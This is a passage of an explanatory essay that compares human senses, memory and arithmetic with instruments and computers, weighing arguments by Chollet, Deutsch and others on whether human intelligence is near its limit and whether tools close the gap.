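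But three subjects and a borderline result are weak evidence. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another experiment with a single-photon source, in which people detected hardly any of the signals. The paper suggests that one pathway in the retina may filter out nearly all single-photon signals, along with most false ones. Pugh also asks what use an animal has for a signal it usually misses. Tinsley's own subjects needed 73 photons on average in an ordinary threshold test.

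### Efficiency and scale

Rieke and Baylor compared the eye's cells with the detectors of the 1990s.

| Detector | Share of photons detected | False signals per second | Response or readout time | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod | 25% | 0.012 | 300 milliseconds | 3–4 |
| Cone (daylight vision) | 5% | Over 1,000 | 50 milliseconds | 3–4 |
| Photomultiplier tube | 25% | 5–10 | Under 0.00001 milliseconds | Over 100 million |
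| CCD camera chip, one pixel | 75% | 1 | 100 milliseconds | About 60 |

For its area, the rod produces about a fifth as many false signals as the camera chip, even though the rod works at body temperature and the chip was at 10 °C. Newer cameras are better. The one that Tinsley and colleagues used to catch the partner photons detects about 95 per cent of them, roughly three times the share they give for the whole eye. Astronomers also cool their cameras far below freezing, which removes most of the false signals. An eye couldn't survive that cooling, so a cooled camera can get below the limit on false signals that applies to a warm detector.

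On these figures, a 10-metre telescope making a 16-hour exposure detects more than a trillion times as much light as a dark-adapted eye. The larger mirror contributes a factor of about two million, the longer exposure about 190,000, and the better detector at most three. The telescope would therefore still detect hundreds of billions of times as much light as an eye with perfect detectors. The gain in the faintest visible object is smaller, because the telescope also collects more of the sky's own glow.

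The rods' excellence doesn't extend to the whole observer. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* stresses that in the 1942 experiment the randomness of light, which is outside the observer, largely decided whether someone saw a given flash. This randomness explains variation from flash to flash, but it explains little about how much light people needed on average. A perfect detector with no noise would need only one photon, so it would catch 60 per cent of flashes that delivered an average of 0.92 photons to the eye. The 1942 observers needed about 90 photons to reach the same rate, or a hundred times as much light. Losses in the eye explain part of the difference, and observers' caution about false signals explains much of the rest. A system with nearly perfect parts can still be far from perfect as a whole, so good neurons would not be enough to show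 that people reason almost as well as possible.

### Hearing and thermal noise

The quietest sounds people can hear move the eardrum by about a picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom. Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025) estimate in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?* that such a sound delivers about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to the ear before the listener notices it. This is not far below the energy of the flashes in the 1942 experiment.

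Bergevin and colleagues also examine a well-known argument of Bialek's that the ear detects signals smaller than its own thermal noise. Sound reaches the nerves through hair cells, each with a bundle of tiny bristles that bends as the fluid around it moves. Heat makes the bundle jitter all the time. If its stiffness is κ, the typical size of the jitter is

*x* = √(*k*T/κ)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. With κ at 0.001 newtons per metre, *x* is about 2 nanometres. The membrane that carries the hair cells moves only about 0.1 nanometres at the threshold of hearing, so the signal appears to be twenty times smaller than the noise.

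Averaging could let the ear detect a signal smaller than the random jitter. Averaging *N* independent measurements shrinks the jitter by a factor of √*N*. An ear that combined 400 measurements, from several cells over a fraction of a second, would bring the noise down to the size of the signal. But nobody has measured the jitter inside a living mammal's inner ear, and the ear also uses energy to amplify faint sounds. Bergevin and colleagues therefore rate the claim "unclear", and note that Bialek's earlier claim that quantum uncertainty limits the ear turned out to be wrong.

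Amplification may help less than it seems to. In *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles*, Song, Lee and Ahn (2015) built an artificial hair cell with active feedback. This strengthened the cell's response but didn't lower the smallest force the cell could detect, because the feedback also heated the bundle. There is wider support for the weaker claim that hair cells work near the level of thermal noise. *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion*, a review of the sense of balance, estimates that the energy reaching each hair cell at the human threshold is about the same as that of thermal motion.

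A much larger instrument of a different design can still detect far smaller movements than the ear can. In 2015 the LIGO observatory detected a gravitational wave that changed the relative length of its two 4-kilometre arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/250,000 of the distance the eardrum moves at the threshold of hearing.

### Aperture and exposure in thinking

Most of these properties have rough equivalents in thinking. Aperture would be how much material a mind can take in and relate at once, and exposure would be how long it can keep working on one problem. Wavelength would be the kinds of pattern it can grasp at all. The share of photons that a detector catches corresponds to Chollet's ratio of skill to experience.

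Human thought has a much longer exposure than human sight. The eye starts afresh several times a second, but a mathematician can work on one proof for years, building on each day's results. Deutsch's view implies that human thought has no gaps in the wavelengths it can detect, while Wait But Why's implies that it has some. Smith's "cloud laws" could fall in such a gap, or they could be a problem of aperture, meaning that people would understand the pattern if they could hold enough of it in mind.

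The eye supports Chollet's case because it shows that evolution can bring a ratio within a small factor of its upper limit. But it also shows that a limit on the ratio does little to restrict the total. If people learned a third as much from each example as an ideal learner, a system with vastly more examples and time could still surpass them at most tasks. Chollet would answer that people can get much of that extra scale from external tools, as astronomers do from telescopes.

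Telescopes are a poor guide to how mental effort adds up. Two mirrors collect twice as many photons as one, wherever they stand. Two people who think about a problem may solve it twice as fast, make the same mistake, or find something neither would have found alone. Some mental work, such as checking a long list of cases, does add up like light. Other problems may be more like resolving fine detail, which a telescope with too narrow an opening can't do however long it observes. We can't learn from telescopes which kind of problem is more common.

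Thought also has no agreed unit of input. A photon is the same for a rod cell in the eye and a camera, and physicists can calculate how sharp an eye of a given size could be before they test one. Nobody can yet calculate that a person extracts, for example, 30 per cent of what could be learned from a page of evidence.

Good senses also don't imply good reasoning. Animals have needed to see in dim light for hundreds of millions of years, and absorbing a photon is simple enough for one cell to do, whereas proving theorems is a recent and complex task. In *Thinking about the brain* (2002), Bialek says that brains do some tasks better than others because they are not general-purpose computers, a view that Deutsch would reject. Bialek does find that people perform near-optimally in a few tasks that involve some computation, such as noticing a tendency towards symmetry in random patterns. In *Perspectives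 on theory at the interface of physics and biology* (2015), he adds that nerve cells in a fly's visual system estimate motion to within a factor of two of the physical limit, but he also warns against assuming optimality because the idea is attractive. Outside photon counting, it is hard to measure the noise entering the human visual system, so there have been few direct tests in people.

### How far the sensory gap should shift an opinion

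Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the evidence. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that human intelligence is far from its ceiling and that it is near. They then learn that machines greatly surpass the human senses. What matters is how much more strongly they would have expected this on the first view than on the second. If they would have given it a 95 per cent chance on the first view and 80 per cent on the second, the probability that intelligence is far from its ceiling becomes

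(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The discovery has moved them from 50 to 54 per cent. If the 80 per cent were 30 per cent instead, it would have moved them to 76 per cent, a substantial change.

Whether 80 or 30 per cent is the better figure depends on why instruments outperform the senses. The trillionfold gap in collected light makes 80 per cent or higher easier to defend. Engineers could build a 10-metre mirror however well people reason, and even flawless rods in the retina would not have let the eye keep up. A figure of 30 per cent would make sense if a body with near-perfect intelligence would probably also have senses that were hard to beat. At 95 per cent, the sensory gap would provide no evidence.

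Listing more instruments adds less evidence than their number suggests, because telescopes, microphones and radio receivers mostly outperform human senses for the same reason. Engineers can choose a size, a temperature and a material that no animal could use. Ten devices would together raise the probability from 50 to 85 per cent if each counted as separate evidence of the weaker kind, but taking this shared reason into account for the telescope already covers most of what the other nine would add.

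## What the gaps in memory and arithmetic say about intelligence

Memory and arithmetic bear more directly on intelligence than eyesight does, because people use both when they reason. But the gap in memory is harder to measure. A manufacturer can state a disk's capacity to the byte, while published estimates of the human brain's capacity differ by a factor of a hundred billion.

### How much people remember

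In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much information people retain in memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests often offered a choice of answers, so even a vague memory could raise the score. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to show how much an intelligent person could guess. Landauer then divided the amount people had retained by the time they had spent studying. Whatever the material, they retained close to two bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer if both answers are equally likely. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

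This seems hard to reconcile with how well people remember pictures. In 1973 Lionel Standing reported showing people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each. He later showed them pairs of one old and one new picture, and they chose the old one 83 per cent of the time. Someone who remembered two thirds of the pictures and guessed on the rest would also score about 83 per cent, so they had retained about 6,600. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. They picked the old object 92 per cent of the time when the alternative was a different kind of thing, and 87 per cent of the time when it was the same object in a different state.

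But recognizing a picture takes much less information than redrawing it. Suppose that the brain keeps a code of *b* bits for each of *N* pictures, and that a new picture seems familiar only if its code happens to match a stored one. The chance of a match is

P = 1 − e^(−*N*/2^*b*)

When both pictures seem familiar, the person has to guess and is wrong half the time. A score of 92 per cent therefore means that P is 0.16, which gives a *b* of 13.8 bits for 2,500 pictures. Brady and colleagues allowed about four more bits for the finer details, for a total of roughly 18 bits per object, or six bits per second of viewing. The same formula gives about three bits per second for Standing's pictures. The rates for people's impressive picture memory are thus within a factor of three of Landauer's estimate.

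Estimates from anatomy are far higher. Most neuroscientists think that memories are stored largely in the strengths of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues examined a tiny block of rat brain for places where one nerve fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in size showed how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. In 17 such pairs, most of them from this block, sizes typically varied by about 8 per cent, while sizes overall varied 60-fold. If each distinguishable size is about 17 per cent larger than the one below it, 26 sizes fit into that range. One synapse can then store log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information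 Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the block with a method that needs fewer assumptions, and found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse.

The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If rat synapses are a fair guide, they could hold some 60 terabytes.

| Measure | What it counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| John von Neumann's early estimate | All the nerve impulses in a lifetime | 10²⁰ |
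| Synapse sizes | Distinguishable strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | About 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| A one-terabyte disk, for comparison | Everything it can store | 8 × 10¹² |
| Landauer's tests | What people show that they remember | Somewhat over 10⁹ |

The synapse estimate and Landauer's differ so much because they measure different quantities. Multiplying bits by synapses gives a physical capacity, which assumes that the brain could set every synapse independently and read each one back. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* likewise distinguishes what an ideal observer could read from the synapses from what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. Old memories also fade as new ones replace them. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, note that this overwriting happens automatically when a synapse has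 only a limited number of possible strengths.

Writing to synapses is also slow. A synapse often fails to pass on a signal, so it has to average many signals to set its strength precisely. Bartol and colleagues calculate that this takes between six seconds and 22 minutes, depending on how reliable and how busy the synapse is. Many synapses are also presumably used for other things, such as processing what the eyes see.

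Landauer's estimate also leaves things out, including skills such as riding a bicycle. He titled his reply to a critic *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

A one-terabyte disk holds thousands of times as much as people have been shown to remember, but less than a fiftieth of what their synapses might hold. It is fair to base the instrument argument on the larger gap, the one in usable memory, because people can't reason with information they can't retrieve. But the comparison gives no reason to think the brain is short of space.

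### Ten bits per second

The rate at which people take in information limits how much of that space they could ever fill. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

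People take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's Cube and then solve it from memory without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a competitor has to take in about 65 bits. One record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. People have reached 18 bits per second when memorizing a shuffled pack of cards and 5 when memorizing binary digits.

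At 10 bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, in 80 years. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a century without sleep would give less than 4 gigabytes, and they add at most 0.8 gigabytes for the genome. On these figures, the synapses have room for about ten thousand times as much as a person could put into them.

But the senses take in far more. A single cone, one of the eye's daylight cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about 100 million. Meister told The Transmitter that they call it "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

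The ratio is less certain than either rate because the two rates are measured differently. The typist's rate excludes everything a reader could have predicted. The cones' rate is their full capacity, as if each cone saw something unrelated to its neighbours, although most of a real scene is highly predictable. *Vision* (2025) cites an older estimate that people recognize about 40 bits per second out of roughly a megabyte per second leaving the retina. That gives a ratio of about 200,000, which is still very large but 500 times smaller than the first ratio.

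The figure for behaviour also depends on what researchers count. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if they count sounds but only about 13 if they count words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025). Zheng and Meister's table runs from 5 to 50 bits per second, with object recognition at the top. Even 50 bits per second would raise the lifetime total only to about 10 gigabytes.

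A more serious objection is that people may absorb far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which the brains of kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to them. Learning that edges fall within a 40-degree range instead of anywhere in 180 degrees takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good answer for that one statistic, but learning to recognize a thousand faces might take many more bits. Zheng and Meister also grant that some unconscious route into memory is conceivable.

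The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a different objection in The New York Times (2024), that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* how both views can be right. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube requires precise control of many muscles, with constant corrections by touch and sight, but the measure counts only the decision about which face to turn. Similarly, a short sentence can bring to mind much that the speaker and listener already know. Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of thought lies behind these decisions.

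Chess shows why the rate of decisions is a poor measure of intelligence. A grandmaster who takes ten minutes to pick one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A beginner who picks a move in one second produces the same five bits 600 times as fast.

Conscious thought seems to follow only one line at a time, and this finding is more interesting for the instrument argument. Zheng and Meister point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give them a great advantage. They can't find a shortage of neurons that would explain this. In one simulation, a circuit of only 2,000 neurons made simple decisions much as monkeys do. They tentatively suggest that the limit exists because brains evolved to steer an animal, which can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time.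 If so, abstract thought has inherited a restriction unrelated to the problems people now think about. This would support the common-cause version of the argument, but it is still a hypothesis.

### Why long multiplication is hard

A calculator beats a person at multiplication by a much larger factor than you would expect from these rates. For example, the numbers 4,738 and 6,259 contain about 26 bits between them, so a person can read them in three seconds and could write down their product, 29,655,142, about as quickly. Nearly all the work is in calculating the product. The method taught in school takes 16 single-digit multiplications and produces four rows of figures, with 19 digits in all, which have to be added. This takes a minute or so with pencil and paper. Many people can't do it in their heads, because they forget the early rows while working out the later ones.

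Working memory is the bottleneck. Cowan (2000) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that people can hold about four chunks, fewer than the seven George Miller suggested in 1956. A chunk is a group that a person remembers as one item. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who knows each group.

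Researchers measure the limit by giving people lists to repeat, but the result depends on how much people can rehearse silently or group the items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented silent rehearsal. People then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair. The result also depends on the material, since people can repeat about eight digits or six words but can keep track of only four or five colours, or one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about whether the limit is a fixed number of chunks or a supply of attention that a person divides among them.

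Chunking helps with this limit but doesn't remove it. Someone who has to relate twenty items can arrange them in four familiar groups of five, if they can treat each group as a unit. But if all 190 pairs matter, grouping hides most of the relations. The rows of a multiplication are also hard to chunk, because their digits form no familiar pattern.

People fail to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, though the task needs very little hardware. About a thousand logic gates, the simplest parts of a digital circuit, can do it in a few billionths of a second. On any estimate of its computing power, the brain has more than enough hardware for this. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, has 650,000 artificial neurons, which Zheng and Meister compare to a few square millimetres of the brain's cortex. People lack a way to use their visual machinery for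 arithmetic.

Some people partly overcome these limits. Children who practise for years on an abacus can learn to calculate on an imagined one, which lets them use their visual memory. Memory champions imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the items they have to remember along the route. Zheng and Meister regard this as a trick for fitting an unnatural task to a brain that evolved for navigation. In both cases, people perform much better with the same brain once they translate the task into one that suits it.

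This mismatch weakens the instrument argument, because the calculator's enormous lead mostly reflects how poorly the brain suits arithmetic. The brain may be much better suited to judging character or spotting a promising idea, and we can't infer from arithmetic how it compares with the best possible system at those tasks. The calculator's lead is therefore weak evidence for Muehlhauser's suggestion that machines could lead by as much in general reasoning.

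But if a brain can be billions of times slower than a simple circuit at a task it didn't evolve for, it may also be far from the best possible at other recent tasks, including much of science and engineering. Bostrom's point about clumsy general-purpose thinking would then apply to some of the work people value most. Whether it does depends on how closely that work resembles long multiplication. Checking a long proof is much like it, because each step must be exact and depends on earlier ones. Choosing which theorem to try to prove may be more like recognizing a face. Most research includes both kinds of work, so people could be very far from the ceiling at some parts and fairly close at others.

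### Whether better memory means better reasoning

The components version of the instrument argument depends on memory being part of intelligence, and the statistics on working memory give this some support. Psychologists usually test working memory by making people remember and think at once, for example by checking a sum after each word of a list and then recalling the words. When Phillip Ackerman and colleagues combined many such studies in 2005, they found an average correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. In the same year, Michael Kane and colleagues reanalysed 14 sets of data. To remove the peculiarities of any single test, they compared what several memory tests had in common with what several reasoning tests did, and found a typical correlation of 0.72. Working memory therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the differences in reasoning scores.

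These correlations don't show that a larger working memory would make someone reason better. People who can concentrate and ignore distractions do better on both kinds of test, so attention might explain much of the link.

Researchers have used training to test whether improving memory also improves reasoning. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who practised a demanding memory task improved on reasoning tests. Later experiments mostly failed to confirm this when the comparison group also practised something engaging. Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications in 2016 and found no convincing evidence that memory training improves reasoning.

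But these failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training may never have enlarged working memory. Around 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues trained a student to repeat lists of digits. After some 230 hours of practice, he had gone from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to turn groups of digits into running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he managed about six. He had learned a technique for digits, and his working memory was apparently no larger than before. If most training works this way, nobody has yet tested what a larger working memory would do for reasoning. A machine could be designed with one, although Bostrom warns, in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips would be misleading.

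In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals. A screen showed five numerals for about a fifth of a second, then covered them with white squares, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in ascending order. He succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, while university students managed about 40 per cent. Critics objected that Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task in 2009, and they matched him. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result the next year. The experiments therefore show that a chimpanzee can do about as well as a trained person at this kind of memory, though not that chimpanzees have better memories than people. People's much greater ability to reason must therefore come mostly from something else.

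Long-term memory is even less closely connected with reasoning. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues studied ten people with outstanding memories, most of them memory champions, and reported in 2003 that they were not exceptionally intelligent. Nearly all of them used the imagined walk. Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, knew thousands of books by heart but had a below-average IQ and needed help with daily life. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, slightly more than before the operation.

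Molaison could still draw on what he had learned before the surgery, and an IQ test takes only an hour or two. He could hardly have spent ten years building a scientific theory, because reasoning over long periods requires some way of keeping results. Storage therefore matters for intellectual work, even though it adds little to the quality of a single inference. A modest amount of reliable storage may be enough to keep those results.

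### Forgetting

Forgetting may even help people form general ideas, as Shereshevskii's trouble with faces suggests. Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that the brain forgets partly to make better decisions, since many details of past events happened by chance and won't recur.

Forgetting details can make predictions more accurate. Suppose a commute takes 30 minutes on average and varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of five minutes. Someone who predicts tomorrow's commute from a perfect memory of one day will have a typical error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 minutes. Someone who remembers only the average of a hundred days will have a typical error of 5.02 minutes. Even the best possible prediction would have a typical error of five minutes, because of the random variation.

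But the improvement comes from taking the average, not from losing the records. A system that keeps all hundred records can calculate the same average. If it later learns that rain slows the traffic, it can also calculate separate averages for wet and dry days, which a commuter who kept only the overall average can't do. Forgetting is most useful to a mind that has trouble ignoring what it remembers, or that would take too long to search through it. People may need to forget for both reasons, but a machine that can store everything and still summarize it well would not have to.

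## Whether people with tools already match the advantages of machines

People can write things down instead of relying on memory. A commuter who logs every journey in a spreadsheet can calculate averages for wet and dry days as well as any machine. In the posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet made the same point about machines' advantages in speed and memory, calling them "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". If he is right, it is a mistake to compare devices with unaided people, as the instrument argument does.

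Chollet's conversion ratio excludes speed and memory by definition, so the testable claim is about performance, namely that people with tools can do what a mind with more built-in speed and memory could do. Noah Smith takes Chollet to mean groups of people with the computing tools that existed before AI. The claim needs some limit like this on which tools count, because anyone can match a machine by using it.

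### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch's argument is more ambitious. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the passage of *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can provide both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that no tool could provide, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he regards that belief as "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He gave more of the reasoning in a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*:

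1. The brain is a universal computer, so apart from limits on speed and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Another mind's hardware can therefore be better only in speed and memory.
3. People can add both, using whatever technology made the other mind fast.
4. Special hardware for some kind of insight would still just exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could do the same job.
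5. So people can reach any explanation that another mind can reach.

Strictly, a universal computer needs unlimited storage, which no brain has. One commenter in the online discussion raises this objection, and another answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is a fair answer, but it makes the person universal only in combination with the added memory. Universality is also a low bar, since a programmable pocket calculator with enough extra memory would meet it without understanding anything.

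Universality also doesn't limit how long a problem takes. A person carrying out one step of a program each second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to repeat what a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second does in one second. Deutsch accepts that some problems would take too long, and replies that people could use the same technology as a faster mind. But then the computer carries out the steps and the person sees only the result. The person's thinking speeds up only as far as they can absorb what the computer has found.

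Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In 2016 three researchers used a computer to prove that any way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue leaves three numbers of the same colour that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a person reading 25 characters a second would need about 250,000 years to read it. It is not supernatural, and people have good reason to trust it because they understand the program that checked it. But nobody can hold the proof in mind, and nobody has found a short explanation of why the number is 7,825. Deutsch's choice between explicable and supernatural leaves out facts whose shortest explanation may be too long for a person to absorb.

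The argument still doesn't explain how anyone finds the right program. Universality guarantees that a person could run it, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs just 1,000 bits long. Two universal computers may differ enormously in how many they have to try to find one that solves a given problem. Chollet's ratio is about this search, so Deutsch could be right about universality even if people were very inefficient learners.

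A commenter makes a similar point about his own childhood. In kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, the basis of all digital computing, so he could have carried out any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and he couldn't have worked out a step he had forgotten. The example shows that being a universal explainer doesn't follow from being a universal computer. It doesn't refute Deutsch, who also thinks that explaining takes more than computing.

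### Which people count

Critics on internet forums ask whether universality begins at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If there is a sharp line, it is odd that being a few points below it matters so much while being any number of points above it adds only speed. Otherwise, universality comes in degrees, and there may be degrees of it beyond what the smartest person has.

Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this point when he interviewed Deutsch. He cited a literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that hardware sets such a limit only in cases like brain damage. He said the cause in so many people must be software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. He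 compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. He would presumably tell the forum critics that IQ measures how much of a particular intellectual culture someone has absorbed, so no score marks a hardware limit.

Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins correlate at about 0.8 even when they grow up in different families. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. This is possible, but nobody has identified the trait, and inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

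Another difficulty for Deutsch's position is his guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons to install one. If he is right, nearly all the difference between people and apes is programming, and a still better program might make another large difference on the same hardware. Deutsch rules this out by assuming the claim in dispute, that no level exists above the ability to explain.

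### When a tool is part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind*, the paper that introduced Otto and his notebook, Clark and Chalmers argue that using an external tool can be part of thinking, without making any claim about universality. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit, so Clark and Chalmers count the turning on the screen as part of the players' thinking. The example shows that tools can take over steps of reasoning as well as store the results.

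Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. In their example, Otto's notebook qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, trusts its contents automatically, and consciously accepted each entry in the past. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and they expect the internet to fail several of the four for most people. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two parts of their argument, one about processing outside the brain, as with a calculator that someone always carries, and one about beliefs outside the brain, as with the notebook. The instrument argument is mostly about processing, so a tool can be relevant to it without storing any of its user's beliefs.

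A slow connection between tool and brain matters more for this comparison than for Clark and Chalmers's account of belief. They imagine Lucy, whose biological memory has only a narrow link to the rest of her mind, and reasonably point out that she still believes what she can recall. But the speed at which the parts of a mind exchange information affects how much it can work out in an hour. Otto may know the museum's address as well as anyone, and still be unable to follow a fast conversation that depends on twenty entries in his notebook.

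In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark extends the idea to AI and describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature.

### Five hundred variables in a notebook

Towell considers the appeal to external tools the weakest point in Chollet's case. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still relate only a few at a time. Towell puts the limit at seven, so Cowan's estimate of about four chunks would strengthen his objection.

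The number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of variables in each. Among 500 variables there are 500 × 499 ÷ 2, or 124,750, pairs and 500 × 499 × 498 ÷ 6, or 20,708,500, triples. A person who spent ten seconds on each would finish the pairs in 43 eight-hour days. The triples would take about 29 years and the sets of four about 3,600 years, at 250 working days a year.

But Chollet's tools include software as well as notebooks. A laptop can quickly measure how closely each pair of variables is related, then do the same for triples and list the ten strongest relations, so the person has only a few variables to think about. This answers Towell when the person can tell the software what kind of relation to look for.

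Some patterns can't be detected by looking at only a few variables at a time. For example, a lamp might be wired to a panel of 500 switches so that it lights whenever an odd number of eight particular switches are on. Suppose all the switches are repeatedly set at random while an observer watches any seven of them. The lamp is on half the time however those seven are set, so the observer learns nothing about which switches control it. There are about 9 × 10¹⁶ groups of eight, and a computer checking a billion a second would need almost three years to try them all.

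But a person who knows the right algebra can solve the problem with a laptop in under a second. Each setting of the panel gives one equation, and slightly more than 500 equations are enough to identify the eight switches. The person chooses the method that finds the pattern, without ever seeing it across the whole panel. Counting combinations therefore exaggerates the person's handicap, because a good method may avoid checking most of them.

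The lamp is a favourable case for people because its rule takes one sentence to state. If the lamp also flickered at random, the simple algebra would fail. Smith's "cloud laws" would be harder still, since they have no short rule behind them, and he doubts that people could overcome this by working in groups.

Smith's own account of Zeiss, the German mirror maker, complicates this argument. Smith says nobody at Zeiss can explain how the company makes such good glass, because each employee knows different tricks and some don't notice that they use them. So people as a group can evidently use a diffuse pattern through practice and trial and error, though probably much more slowly than a machine that takes in all the records at once.

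### Whether AlphaFold is a tool

Towell's test case is AlphaFold, whose 2020 version works with the same quantities as the notebook example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and for a chain of 500, this version keeps a record for every pair. It revises these records by examining the amino acids in threes, because the distances among three points must be consistent with one another. No person could do this by hand.

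Towell is only partly right to blame people's earlier failure on working memory. Before AlphaFold, biologists had realized that when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other. By about 2011, researchers were using statistical software to find such links across whole proteins and predict some proteins' shapes. AlphaFold's designers built on this work. People with conventional tools had therefore already used patterns that spanned hundreds of amino acids, but their predictions were much less accurate than AlphaFold's.

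If biologists who use AlphaFold count as people with tools, they have matched the machine. On Clark and Chalmers's view of calculators, AlphaFold could count as part of the mind of a biologist who uses it every day. But then the external-tools claim could hardly be false, because anything a machine achieves would also count as an achievement of whoever runs it.

A more useful question is who found the method. A calculator follows a procedure that its user could carry out more slowly. AlphaFold's method for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence came from training on known proteins, and Towell says that no human can follow the reasoning behind its predictions, although biologists can check them by crystallizing the protein. In that respect, AlphaFold did something that people had to do for earlier tools. But people chose the problem, designed the training and spent decades collecting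 the known structures, and Deutsch could reasonably count all of that as human knowledge.

*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes distributed cognition, an approach in which researchers study people and their devices as one system, so they don't have to decide where the individual ends. Biologists with AlphaFold clearly form a better system than biologists without it, but measuring how much the biologists contribute requires comparing that system with AlphaFold working alone.

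### Chess players and their engines

Chess has the longest record of people using machines to make decisions. Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, a year after he lost to the computer Deep Blue. Each player could consult a chess program, or engine, which could calculate tactics while the player planned. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed teams with several engines, and Kasparov concluded that managing the engines well could make up for being weaker at chess.

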